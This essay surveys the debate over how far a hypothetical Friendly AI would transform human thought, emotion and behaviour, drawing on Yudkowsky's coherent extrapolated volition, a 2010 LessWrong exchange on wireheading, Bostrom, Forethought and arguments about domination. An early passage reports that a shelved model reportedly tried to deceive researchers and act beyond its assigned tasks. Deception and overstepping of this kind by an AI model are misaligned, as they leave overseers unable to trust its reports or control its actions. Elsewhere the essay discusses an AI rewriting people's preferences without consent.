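# Would a Friendly AI Change How People Think, Feel and Behave, and Could Anyone Foresee It?

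## What the disagreement is about

A Friendly AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than people, that reliably acts for human good. Such a system would by definition have great power over the world. Writers disagree about how much it would change human life. Some expect it to remake society, including how people think and feel. Others expect it to remove dangers and hardships, such as war and disease, but leave most of human life recognisable.

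The idea of Friendly AI comes from the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied the term to AI systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. The definition covers only outward conduct, so the machine doesn't need a copy of the human instinct for friendship. The definition also doesn't list approved actions. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller there would direct cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents, even if its programmers had picked the wrong one.

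So nobody can tell from the definition how much a Friendly AI would change people. That depends on what is good for them, which is a large part of what the two camps dispute. Yudkowsky summarized the aim as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". Eliminating stupidity would mean changing how people think, though the word "involuntary" seems to leave room for anyone who would rather stay as they are.

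The term's usage has since shifted. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, reserves the term for superintelligences that produce good outcomes. Under the entry's definition, a Friendly AI need not be amiable or even sentient. Researchers mostly replaced the phrase with "AI alignment" from around 2015. Some work still uses the phrase more loosely. For example, *Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) connects it with fairer and more equitable development of AI in general. The dispute about human nature concerns the older, narrower sense.

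No such system exists, and the models of late 2026 are imperfectly aligned. In September OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's bar for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

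### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 several LessWrong contributors debated this question. One had argued that a Friendly AI ought to put everyone into permanent bliss by stimulating the brain, a practice known as wireheading. This contributor thought those who objected had stopped thinking too early and were picturing a Friendly AI as an add-on with limited functions that would make a few parts of life easier. The contributor instead expected an unstoppable force that would affect everything after it and inevitably revolutionise how people feel, think and behave.

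The replies do not fit that description of the other side very well. One respondent readily conceded immense change. This respondent had no objection to moving much of humanity into software if prudence demanded it, and could accept major changes in social norms, but did not believe that people would end up as wireheads. Another complained that the first writer kept claiming to know in which particular direction a Friendly AI would take things. The replies also argued that a Friendly AI stops when stopping is appropriate, and that it might conceivably do nothing except respond to threats to humanity's existence.

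The charge of timidity was therefore mistaken. Someone who expects enormous change but refuses to say what kind is not picturing a limited add-on, and it is possible to expect an AI to hold back while believing it is immensely powerful. The participants were answering different questions, and much later writing on the subject also confuses them.

### Could, would, and what anyone can know

Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI could change nearly everything about people. He saw no fundamental boundary, physical or ethical, that would keep humanity as it is now, and he pointed out that none had stopped people from moving from hunting and gathering to the internet, although almost every step met with protest. He also thought the means could soon be available. He argued that an AI that solved protein folding would have nanotechnology as soon as commercial laboratories could fill its orders for custom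 DNA and protein. Programs can now predict the folded shapes of most proteins, and no such nanotechnology has followed, so this route at least was longer than he supposed. His more general claim, which does not depend on this route, is that people can set a lower bound on what a mind beyond their own could do, by naming some of those things, but cannot set an upper bound.

What such an AI *would* change is a separate question from what it *could* change. LessWrong warns that a machine able to create a splendid future may not do so. A machine that means well may also leave an ability unused. A Friendly AI would have to settle, in Yudkowsky's words, "how much of the future should be decided", and whether to acquire the power to decide it at all.

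His own guesses show how much room this leaves. In 2001 he thought it likely that the AI would become a kind of operating system for the whole Solar System and would step in if one mind tried to torture another. Everyone then alive could choose between moving into software, with an equal share of the Solar System to live on, and staying on Earth. Those who stayed would keep their rights, and the AI would keep an unobtrusive but permanent presence among them. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) again assumed vast power but pictured an AI that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. He called this only the thought of a merely human mind and held that programmers must not build it in. Instead, the AI should take its values from coherent extrapolated volition, his 2004 proposal that it act on what humanity would want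 if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

If, as in the 2001 offer, the AI gives people the means to change themselves and leaves the choice to them, the outcome depends on what they choose. Human nature as we now know it could end without the AI itself altering anyone's mind, or most people could decline the offer. What a Friendly AI would change therefore depends on both the AI's conduct and how people respond, and evidence about one may be of little use in predicting the other.

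The disagreement is also about what anyone can foresee. After setting out his scenario in some detail, Yudkowsky allowed that it might be as wrong as the best guesses of a thousand or a million years ago. Radical change and unpredictable change are easy to separate, though this literature often presents them together. Fortune (2026) contrasted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity, an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress, with that of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, in which the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal. The wireheading forecast, however, was both radical and quite specific, and a modest change could be just as hard to predict as a large one.

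People who appeal to this sort of ignorance tend to overlook that "most of human life will stay recognisable" is also a forecast. If nobody can know where a Friendly AI would lead, nobody can know that it would lead somewhere familiar, so the cautious-sounding view has no initial advantage over the extravagant one.

### Five levels of change

Even people who agree on the question may mean different things by "change". Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that in the most important ways the 2030s "may not be wildly different", since people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He then wrote that in other, still very important ways they are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. Both statements can be true. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the first sets a low bar for "not wildly different", because people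 in 1000 BCE also loved their families and swam in lakes.

It helps to separate five levels at which people's lives might change:

- **circumstances**: the wealth, health, dangers and tools that people live with;
- **behaviour**: what they do;
- **social norms**: shared rules of conduct that people follow partly because others expect it and disapprove of breaches;
- **personality and emotion**: what people are typically like, and what they feel about what happens to them;
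- **the brain's basic design**: the inherited machinery that makes those feelings possible in the first place.

Attitudes to work show how much these can differ. Altman's essay is a convenient guide because it touches on all five and because the first step it recommends is close to building a Friendly AI: a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Altman's company sells AI, so he has reason to make the future sound comfortable.

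Altman expects circumstances to change beyond recognition, with abundant intelligence and energy, and robots running the supply chains that build more robots. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* starts from the limiting case, a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort.) Altman also expects behaviour to change, as whole classes of jobs disappear and people find other things to do and want, much as they did after the industrial revolution. But changed circumstances don't have to change behaviour. Someone who doesn't need wages can still go to a workshop every morning, and some very rich people already do something similar.

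A separate matter is the norm in many societies that adults should earn a living, and that those who could but don't deserve less respect. If people no longer needed wages, this disapproval might last for generations, leaving people who lived comfortably ashamed of being idle, or it might fade within a decade. Altman expects a new social contract to emerge gradually and to look like a big change only in retrospect. He imagines that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would call what many people do today fake work, a game for those with plenty to eat.

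He expects less change in how people feel. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to people today, and has "no doubt" that they will feel important and satisfying to those who do them. On this view, people will still take pride in work after the need for it has gone. His main support is the comparison with the farmer, which is weak because the jobs that would puzzle the farmer still produce things that other people want and cannot get without somebody's labour. A Friendly AI would test whether work stays satisfying when that labour is no longer needed, which the move from farm to office did not.

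Altman also assumes that the brain's basic design will not change. He writes that people are hard-wired to care about what other people think and do, and that they do not care much about machines, so they will keep making things for each other. Yet he later supposes that the 2030s may bring high-bandwidth links between brains and computers, and that some people will "plug in" while many live much as before. The argument from hard-wiring would no longer apply to anyone who could edit their wish for other people's approval or their capacity for boredom. Such a person might feel the satisfaction of a good day's work without having done any, or might stop wanting that satisfaction.

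Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* takes the opposite view of where the process ends. Sotala argues that technology loosens constraints in people's environment, in their bodies and eventually in their minds. As each constraint goes, people are tempted to shed whatever existed only to cope with it, which puts human universals such as marriage, mourning, music and jokes at risk. People who refuse to shed these things will have to compete with people who do. The point about competition may not apply in a world with a Friendly AI, since a system able to police the Solar System could presumably also protect people who prefer to keep them, although the temptation to give them up would remain.

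Altman and Sotala agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both expect circumstances and behaviour to be transformed. They disagree about whether these changes would go on to alter feeling and then the design of the brain, or would stop somewhere along the way. What counts as "recognisable" also depends on the observer. Altman remarks that progress looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, so people who had lived through every step might find their lives ordinary, while a visitor from 2026 would be appalled.

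### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed a Friendly AI or a society that had one. All the evidence therefore comes from analogies, each of which is inexact in a different way.

| Kind of evidence | Question it mainly bears on | Where the resemblance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from the AI's goals | What it would change | They depend on a disputed account of human good, and no existing system can check them |
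| Arguments from abundance and editable minds | What it could change, and what reasons people would have to change | A reason to change is not yet a choice to do so |
| History of technology, norms and minds | How people respond to new circumstances | Human effort stayed necessary throughout, and no earlier technology could make plans of its own |
| Experiments with income, work or brain chemistry | Which changes cause which | Small groups, for short periods, inside a society that otherwise stays the same |
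| Use of today's AI | How people respond to capable machines | The systems are weaker and only imperfectly aligned |
| Surveys of wishes and expectations | What people would choose, and what an AI that heeded them would do | Respondents have never met the conditions they are judging |
| The record of forecasting | What anyone can foresee | Past forecasters faced smaller changes, made by human beings |

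There is also less evidence about the deeper levels. Circumstances, behaviour and norms have changed many times, and historians and economists have studied those changes closely. Emotion is harder to measure, especially for past generations. No population has ever lived with a deliberately altered basic brain design, so claims about what people would do if they could alter it rest almost entirely on argument.

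## Would a Friendly AI choose to change people?

How a Friendly AI treated people would depend on how it worked out what was good for them. The most detailed proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), describes a procedure for finding out what humanity wants but leaves the answer open. Parts of the paper suggest an AI that would interfere very little in people's lives, while others allow for one that would interfere a great deal.

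### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition*, in the paper's sense, is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. A helper could instead advise him to switch, open both boxes, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Knowing someone's volition therefore doesn't settle how far to intervene.

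That case is easy because Fred with one more fact is still clearly Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask, and might come to reject much of what his own people believe. Different chance events along the way would produce different Freds, who would probably write different programs. But today's Fred already wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

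An AI that followed the proposal would do this for everyone. It would start with detailed knowledge of people's minds and estimate how those minds would develop under certain improvements. Roughly, it would try to approximate what a person would believe if they had new knowledge, a year to think, and fifty more years to grow up. It would then look for wishes that the improved versions of people share.

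The definition specifies which improvements count. "Knew more" covers correcting errors of fact, as with the boxes. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way if he spent another week on the problem. "Had grown up farther together" means that the AI extrapolates how people would develop in one another's company, because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

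Another clause, "were more the people we wished we were", comes closest to changing people. Fred has now decided to kill a man named Steve and claims that he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI only has to imagine Fred with less hatred to reach this result. This does not permit it to reduce the real Fred's hatred, although the improved Fred might well want that too.

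Under the remaining clauses, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes converge and reinforce each other, and it keeps options open where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made. People's wishes also determine which of their desires should count and whether something else should replace the whole procedure.

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expected to find better ones. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious.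 At a long distance, they wouldn't understand the wish at all.

Distance also depends on what people are used to. Yudkowsky put the conclusion about Steve at medium distance, but suspected it would seem as short a step as the one about the boxes if people routinely modified themselves. A society that had begun to edit minds might therefore recognise further editing as something it wanted more easily than today's societies would.

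### Why distant wishes can forbid more than they can command

Suppose the AI finds an 80% chance that people's distant extrapolated selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Forbidding one thing rules out far fewer futures than bringing about a particular one. He therefore wanted the AI to require much more agreement to steer humanity toward a specific future than to prevent one, and to let spread, muddle and distance weaken a "yes" faster than a "no".

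This would make it hard for incomprehensible future selves to order a change in human emotion, but quite easy for them to forbid one. The rule would restrain people as well as the AI, because future selves could forbid a change that people today had chosen for themselves and would later regret.

Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one among 60%. He gave no formula, so the formula and numbers in this example are invented. Let the weight of a preference be the percentage of people who have it, multiplied by its strength and by its clarity, where 1 means perfectly clear. Suppose that 60% of people would mildly like the AI to remove jealousy from everyone, with strength 1 and clarity 0.5. Another 10% object, with strength 8 and clarity 1, and the rest have no view. The majority's weight is 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 and the minority's is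 10 × 8 × 1 = 80, so the AI would not remove jealousy.

The same sum would let a passionate minority impose a change. If the 10% wanted jealousy gone and the 60% mildly objected, the removal would win by 80 to 30. The asymmetry between "yes" and "no" makes this less likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these wishes lie at medium distance, and that a wish there keeps a quarter of its weight when it calls for action and three quarters when it opposes action. The removal would then lose by 22.5 to 20.

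| Who wants jealousy removed | Weight for removal | Weight against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, mildly, while 10% strongly object | 30 × 0.25 = 7.5 | 80 × 0.75 = 60 | Jealousy stays |
| 10%, strongly, while 60% mildly object | 80 × 0.25 = 20 | 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 | Jealousy stays, narrowly |

If the minority's strength rose from 8 to 10, its weight for removal would be 25 and the change would go through. This kind of weighing makes it difficult to impose changes but doesn't rule them out. Offering to remove jealousy from people who ask for it would presumably meet much weaker objections, so the scheme should favour offering changes over imposing them, except where people care strongly about what others do to themselves.

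Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on the proposal, applies the same reasoning to animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone, so a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent it.

### First aid or transformation?

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to do fairly little and to satisfice, which means aiming for a good enough outcome instead of the best possible one. It would give "emergency first aid" to civilisation and leave humanity's own work to humanity. It wouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. He pictured a breathing space in which people could grow up, with direct votes gradually taking over as their decisions came to match their volitions. He advised humanity to "Take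 it sloooow" after such an AI arrived. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest interference without consent, but had come to think that this would also remove a good deal of human nature.

He thought that if people chose to go on living under the AI, it should set a few background rules and not optimise the details of individual lives. The rules would work like laws of nature, and anyone could learn them. An AI can intervene very rarely and still change a great deal. His example of a rule that holds today is that people age, weaken and die. An AI that changed only that rule would not have directly altered anyone's mind, but families, careers and mourning could hardly stay as they are.

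Yudkowsky allowed for much more in the same paper. The procedure contains no list of forbidden outcomes, and he was sure even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today. He allowed that humanity might move everyone into software, willing or not. He also imagined that humanity might define a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside it to grow until it fit, much as a six-year-old has to grow up. In his most disturbing case, 80% of people turn out to be selfish when extrapolated, and they vote to exclude the other 20% or to make sure they grow up selfish too. An AI working as designed would then alter people's characters against their will.

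Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting design, because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge". This person would look at the predicted outcome before the AI started and could approve it or switch the AI off, but not edit it.

He also declared the essay obsolete before he published it, two days after writing the first version. He had confused a procedure for asking humanity what arrangement it wants with an arrangement that would be pleasant to live under. He now thought the background rules and the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the pleasant arrangement. He feared that if the starting procedure demanded too much agreement, humanity might never get far beyond the programmers' first attempt, so an outcome that won strongly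 enough might need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. He no longer promised to build in some of the rules, including the one that gives distant wishes more power to forbid than to command. The passages about first aid and slow change are his guesses about what people would want, and an AI of this kind would follow them only if the guesses were right.

The first Friendly AI might not use this procedure at all. Arbital describes it as far too hard for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. Such a system would have much less reason to decide what people should become.

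### The argument for permanent bliss

The contributor who argued for wireheading in 2010 relied on a different account of human good. The argument has these steps:

1. People value activities such as exploring and creating for the enjoyment that they bring.
2. An AI able to rewire brains could supply this enjoyment without the activities.
3. People distrust easy pleasure because anyone who neglects the world around them comes to harm. Once an AI looks after that world, pleasure is no longer a trap.
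4. The best outcome is the one with the greatest total enjoyment, added up over all beings.
5. Direct stimulation produces enjoyment with the fewest resources.
6. A Friendly AI should therefore use all available resources to create as many beings as possible and keep them in bliss.

Those who objected would not mind for long, because the AI could edit their preferences until they wanted it.

Steps 2 and 3 are plausible given the technology both sides assumed. Most of the replies disputed step 1. A woman about to fall off a cliff wants someone to pull her back. Adjusting her brain so that she believed someone had done so would not fulfil her wish, because it concerns the cliff and not her state of mind. Defenders of wireheading answered that she values anything only because her brain approves of it, so an AI might as well produce the approval directly. This confuses where a wish occurs, which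 is always in a brain, with what it is about, which is usually something else.

Step 4 implies that the AI would do better to replace people with simpler creatures built to enjoy themselves. If only total enjoyment counts, human beings are an inefficient way to produce it, because much of the human brain does other things. One participant accepted this consequence. But no one else used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that eliminated humanity for the sake of efficiency, and the argument would no longer describe how people would change.

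The plan to edit the objectors has a separate problem. Another participant imagined an AI that rewires a man to suffer terribly and to want the suffering to continue. His endorsement of his new condition would not justify it, because the AI had produced the endorsement along with the pain. The same must be true of approval that an AI produces along with bliss. An AI that heeded people's existing preferences would also have to count their wish not to have those preferences rewritten.

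Wei Dai, who also took part in the exchange, made a better case. He was willing to judge outcomes by people's preferences instead of their pleasure, but asked how people who had never tried wireheading could know they preferred to live without it. Someone who had never felt much pain might accept a year of torture in return for an extra year of active life, and would be making a mistake. People who turn down bliss may be making a similar mistake about pleasure. A Friendly AI could estimate what they would prefer if they knew how it felt, without putting them through it. Coherent extrapolated volition includes this kind of estimate under its "knew more" clause, so it doesn't automatically protect anyone from wireheading. Surveys on Robert Nozick's "experience machine" can't settle the matter either, because the respondents have never tried one.

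Wei Dai argued that nobody yet understood pleasure and preference well enough to rule out wireheading, though he did not claim it was best. One reply was that a mind could want bliss for as long as the bliss lasted and stop wanting it as soon as it ended. Such a person would be content in both states and not mistaken in either, so there would be no single answer to what they "really" prefer. Another reply compared wireheading to sushi. A man who refuses sushi because he expects to dislike it, and then loves it, was mistaken about the experience, but someone who refuses wireheading usually expects, correctly, that it would feel wonderful.

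The sushi reply is too quick, because a person can expect great pleasure without having much idea of how great it would be. A more serious problem is that experiencing the pleasure may change what the person wants, as it can with heroin, and an AI that simulated the experience would have to simulate that change too. The AI would then have to decide whether the new preference came from learning something or from being changed. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, the answer depends on how people would want the AI to extrapolate them, which nobody knows.

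Wei Dai's point therefore leaves wireheading possible but doesn't make it likely. The original forecast depends on a much stronger assumption, that the AI maximises total pleasure, which the definition of a Friendly AI doesn't require.

### Would people's considered values converge?

An AI that acts only on shared wishes will do more if people's extrapolated wishes agree more. Yudkowsky hoped for agreement partly because he thought many disagreements come from mistakes of fact or reasoning, which more knowledge and thought would remove. He also thought that opposing hatreds, such as those between some Israelis and Palestinians, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. He guessed that agreement was most likely where the need was most obvious.

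*Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is much more doubtful. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI may shape the future. They asked whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what is good and act on it. Many readers will doubt that there is a correct view. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that they can think instead of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection, which brings the question close to Yudkowsky's.

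People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that these things help with almost any aim, so people can agree on them while wanting quite different things in the end. It illustrates this with the main theories of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of good experiences. Others hold that it consists of getting what one wants, or that it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, whatever one feels about them. Today all of them would recommend curing diseases and teaching children to read, but their advice would differ once someone could design minds. A hedonist might fill the future with "happiness machines", blissful beings without real autonomy or growth. Someone who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake would find nearly everything worthwhile missing from that future, while a hedonist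 would see a world of rich and striving human lives as a waste of resources.

Pressure may also explain some of the present agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Past moral progress is weak evidence too, according to Forethought, because people judge the past by their own values, which makes history look like progress towards those values. Some of that progress also happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens can't protest, and someone could design digital minds that never would.

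Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. People's views might diverge further still if they could redesign themselves and each had a differently trained AI adviser. The comparison assumes that reflection leads people in different directions. If it mostly corrects mistakes, people who start with different views could end up agreeing.

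A stronger argument applies even after people have corrected every mistake. Suppose two people both conclude that only happiness matters. They could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. If no objective facts settle these questions, it is hard to see why reflection would lead both people to the same answers. If objective facts do settle them, the right answers may seem alien to most people, who may decline to follow them. For example, someone might suspect that after long reflection they could not justify favouring their partner over a stranger, and still go on favouring their partner.

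How much disagreement about ideals matters depends on what the AI is trying to do. Forethought uses a demanding standard, asking whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. Emergency first aid needs far less agreement, because people who would never agree on the ideal experience can still agree that they don't want to die of cancer. Disagreement about ideals is therefore a reason to doubt that a Friendly AI guided by shared wishes would change everyone to fit one pattern, but it hardly affects the case for first aid.

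Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and war and environmental destruction have ended. This is close to what those who expect limited change have in mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future might fall far short of what is possible, for instance because it was too small or because it treated digital minds badly. An AI content with a good enough outcome could stop there, but one that sought the best possible outcome would have reason to go on, perhaps by creating very different kinds of beings.

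### What the AI might do about disagreement

Where people's wishes don't cohere, the simplest course for the AI is to leave things alone. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If it found no agreement about anything, its designers had probably defined extrapolation badly. In the 2004 version, the AI must not guess in such a case. It should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely.

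Humanity could become far more varied than it is now even if a Friendly AI left people alone, since some people might edit their own minds heavily and others not at all.

Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining than about agreement. One group might use the Milky Way for a fairly familiar utopia while another used the remaining galaxies to create as much wellbeing as possible, and each would have nearly everything it wanted. Groups might also share resources, as when hedonists and admirers of wisdom together create beings who are both blissful and wise.

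Bargaining also rewards threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over some of their resources. Thomas Cederborg raised a related objection to a bargaining scheme in which a randomly chosen person dictates the outcome if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, the others can expect at best 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the scheme. A well-meaning AI that took everyone's wishes into account could still produce a terrible result if its designers chose the wrong rule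 for combining those wishes.

MacAskill would rather aim for "viatopia", where many possible futures remain open and people make major decisions thoughtfully. People would not have to agree on a final goal, and viatopia guards against lock-in, where values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. An AI with this aim might change people very little at first, but it would leave them able to change a great deal later.

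### Would people still be free?

A Friendly AI might change people's position without doing anything to them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that it would be humanity's master however kindly it behaved. Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) sets out the argument before replying to it: people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, and since a friendly superintelligence would dominate them, they should not want one to exist.

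Sparrow took the idea of domination from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without being under the other's control, even if it never interferes. In Pettit's example, a rider lets a horse wander wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

Sparrow considered several solutions and objected to each. An AI that interfered only for people's benefit would, he argued, still be a dictator, if a benevolent one. The AI might instead ask people what they want and carry that out, as a good government does, but citizens can overthrow a government, and Sparrow doubted that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. Designers might make the AI incapable of wanting to act against people, but he questioned whether a machine with such limits would count as an agent, and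 whether anyone could impose them. He also applied Pettit's test of freedom, which is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow argued that people could not meet a superintelligence on those terms, and he expected them to try to please it, as pets do their owners.

Luck replies that every step applies equally well to God. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the first. Suppose that humanity grows decadent with the help of its AI and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. An AI that cannot act against human interests would let this happen, but one that can would intervene. The second future is better, although people in it are less free. On this view, people should want as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that would interfere only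 for the right reasons. Luck compares this power to that of parents, who dominate their children and need that power to care for them properly. Luck admits that adults are not children, and is not confident that a real AI would be the right kind of master.

The reply gives a reason to accept domination in some circumstances, but it does not address Sparrow's claim that people's standing would change. That claim follows almost directly from Pettit's definition if we grant the AI's power. Sparrow's claim about behaviour is a separate and less secure prediction. People who believe in an all-powerful God differ widely in character, and not all of them live in fear. An AI that stayed silent might affect people's daily conduct less than an employer does.

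Yudkowsky thought his proposal avoided handing humanity over to an "external god", because the AI's decisions would come from people's own wishes. This doesn't meet Pettit's standard, because the wishes are those of improved people who don't exist, and actual people couldn't contest the AI's account of them. Pettit might have liked the rule Yudkowsky applied between human beings, that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final. Yudkowsky's reasons were that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of meddling. An AI might have neither fault, and he did not extend the rule to it. Sparrow's objection would stand even if the AI understood Fred perfectly, because Fred still couldn't overrule it. Yudkowsky hoped for a later stage in which people decide by direct vote. That might meet the objection, but only if the AI had no power to disregard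 the result.

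## What abundance and editable minds would change

Even without altering anyone's mind, a Friendly AI could remove many of the problems people now have to think about. Nobody would need to save for old age, keep to well-lit streets at night or stay on good terms with a disagreeable relative in case they had to borrow money. The related habits might then weaken, even though neither the AI nor anyone else had decided to end them.

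### Habits that answer to a need

The argument that a Friendly AI would change human life has four steps, each true only up to a point. Many habits and norms help people cope with scarcity, danger or their dependence on one another. A Friendly AI would remove most of the scarcity and danger, and could do most of what people now rely on others to do. Once a habit no longer helps anyone, people stop rewarding those who keep it and punishing those who don't, and eventually they drop it. If people drop enough of their habits, human life becomes fundamentally different.

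Many habits meet a need, including thrift, locking the door and being polite to the boss. But most serve several purposes. A family dinner feeds everyone cheaply, lets parents find out what their children are up to, and is often enjoyable. Free food would remove only the need to save money. To predict whether families would still eat together, a forecaster would need to know how much each reason matters, and the families themselves may not know.

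An AI also couldn't end every kind of scarcity. However rich everyone becomes, only one team can win a tournament, and only a few houses can stand on a particular cliff. Building more cliffs wouldn't help someone who wants the house their grandparents lived in. People would still compete for such things and keep the norms that go with competition, such as those against cheating and gloating. They also may not feel that they have plenty. Altman expects wonders to become routine very quickly, and expectations to rise as fast as the ability to meet them. If he is right, people could stay envious and ambitious at almost any level of wealth.

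The claim that useless habits lose their support is more plausible for norms than for emotions. A norm depends on people enforcing it, and they may stop bothering once nothing is at stake. An emotion depends partly on inherited wiring, which stays the same when circumstances change. Humans evolved a taste for sugar when sweet food was hard to find, and they still have it now that supermarkets are full of sweet food. Similarly, people might still fear heights even if an AI would always catch them.

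The weakest part of the argument is the last, that people drop what they no longer need. It leaves out that abundance also removes reasons for giving up habits. A shopkeeper who keeps the Sabbath loses a day's takings every week, and some decide they can't afford it. A shopkeeper who lived on what the AI provided would lose nothing by closing. Abundance should therefore help customs that people have dropped because they couldn't afford them, as well as weaken those that people keep for material gain.

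### How far the need for effort could fall

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people to do if the development of superintelligence went well. He describes several kinds of utopia, each solving more problems than the one before.

| Kind of utopia | What it has solved | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Bad laws, unfair distribution, cruel customs | Work, and cope with shortage and illness |
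| Post-scarcity | Shortage of material goods | Some of the work that produces the goods |
| Post-work | The need for human labour | Look after their own fitness, skills and interests |
| Post-instrumental | The need for human effort for any practical purpose | Nothing |
| Plastic | The limits set by human bodies and minds | Nothing, though they may have to decide what to be like |

The last row is named for plasticity, the degree to which people can alter human bodies and minds at will. Writers who expect limited change mostly picture the first three rows, while those who expect radical change picture the last two. A sufficiently capable AI could presumably make all five possible. Yudkowsky's "emergency first aid" would stop well short of the last row, so people might live in a fairly modest utopia even though the AI could provide a much stranger one.

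Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which human effort could become unnecessary. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do everyone's job. He thinks a society could deal with this by developing a leisure culture, which would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation and to get better at them. Matthew Hammerton (2024), who reviewed the book, found this part persuasive. In *deep redundancy*, effort becomes unnecessary in people's spare time too. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles during sleep, and an AI could edit new knowledge and skills into the brain. Someone who took up Italian in retirement, as a leisure culture might encourage, would spend years learning what an edit could add overnight.

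Bostrom doesn't think such people need be bored or unhappy. Anyone who found nothing else to do could use safe, sophisticated wireheading, which could supply a feeling of deep meaning as well as pleasure. The remaining worry is that getting the feeling this way would be a kind of cheating. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges Bostrom's answers by how strict a person is about such cheating.

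Someone who objects only to wireheading could spend their life appreciating art, or scientific truths others had already discovered. Perhaps they would edit their mind to appreciate these better. If they ran out of new art, they could change what they found interesting. They could also rely on small pleasures that stay enjoyable when repeated. Bostrom suggests that a cup of tea on a person's 200th birthday may be worth as much as one a century earlier.

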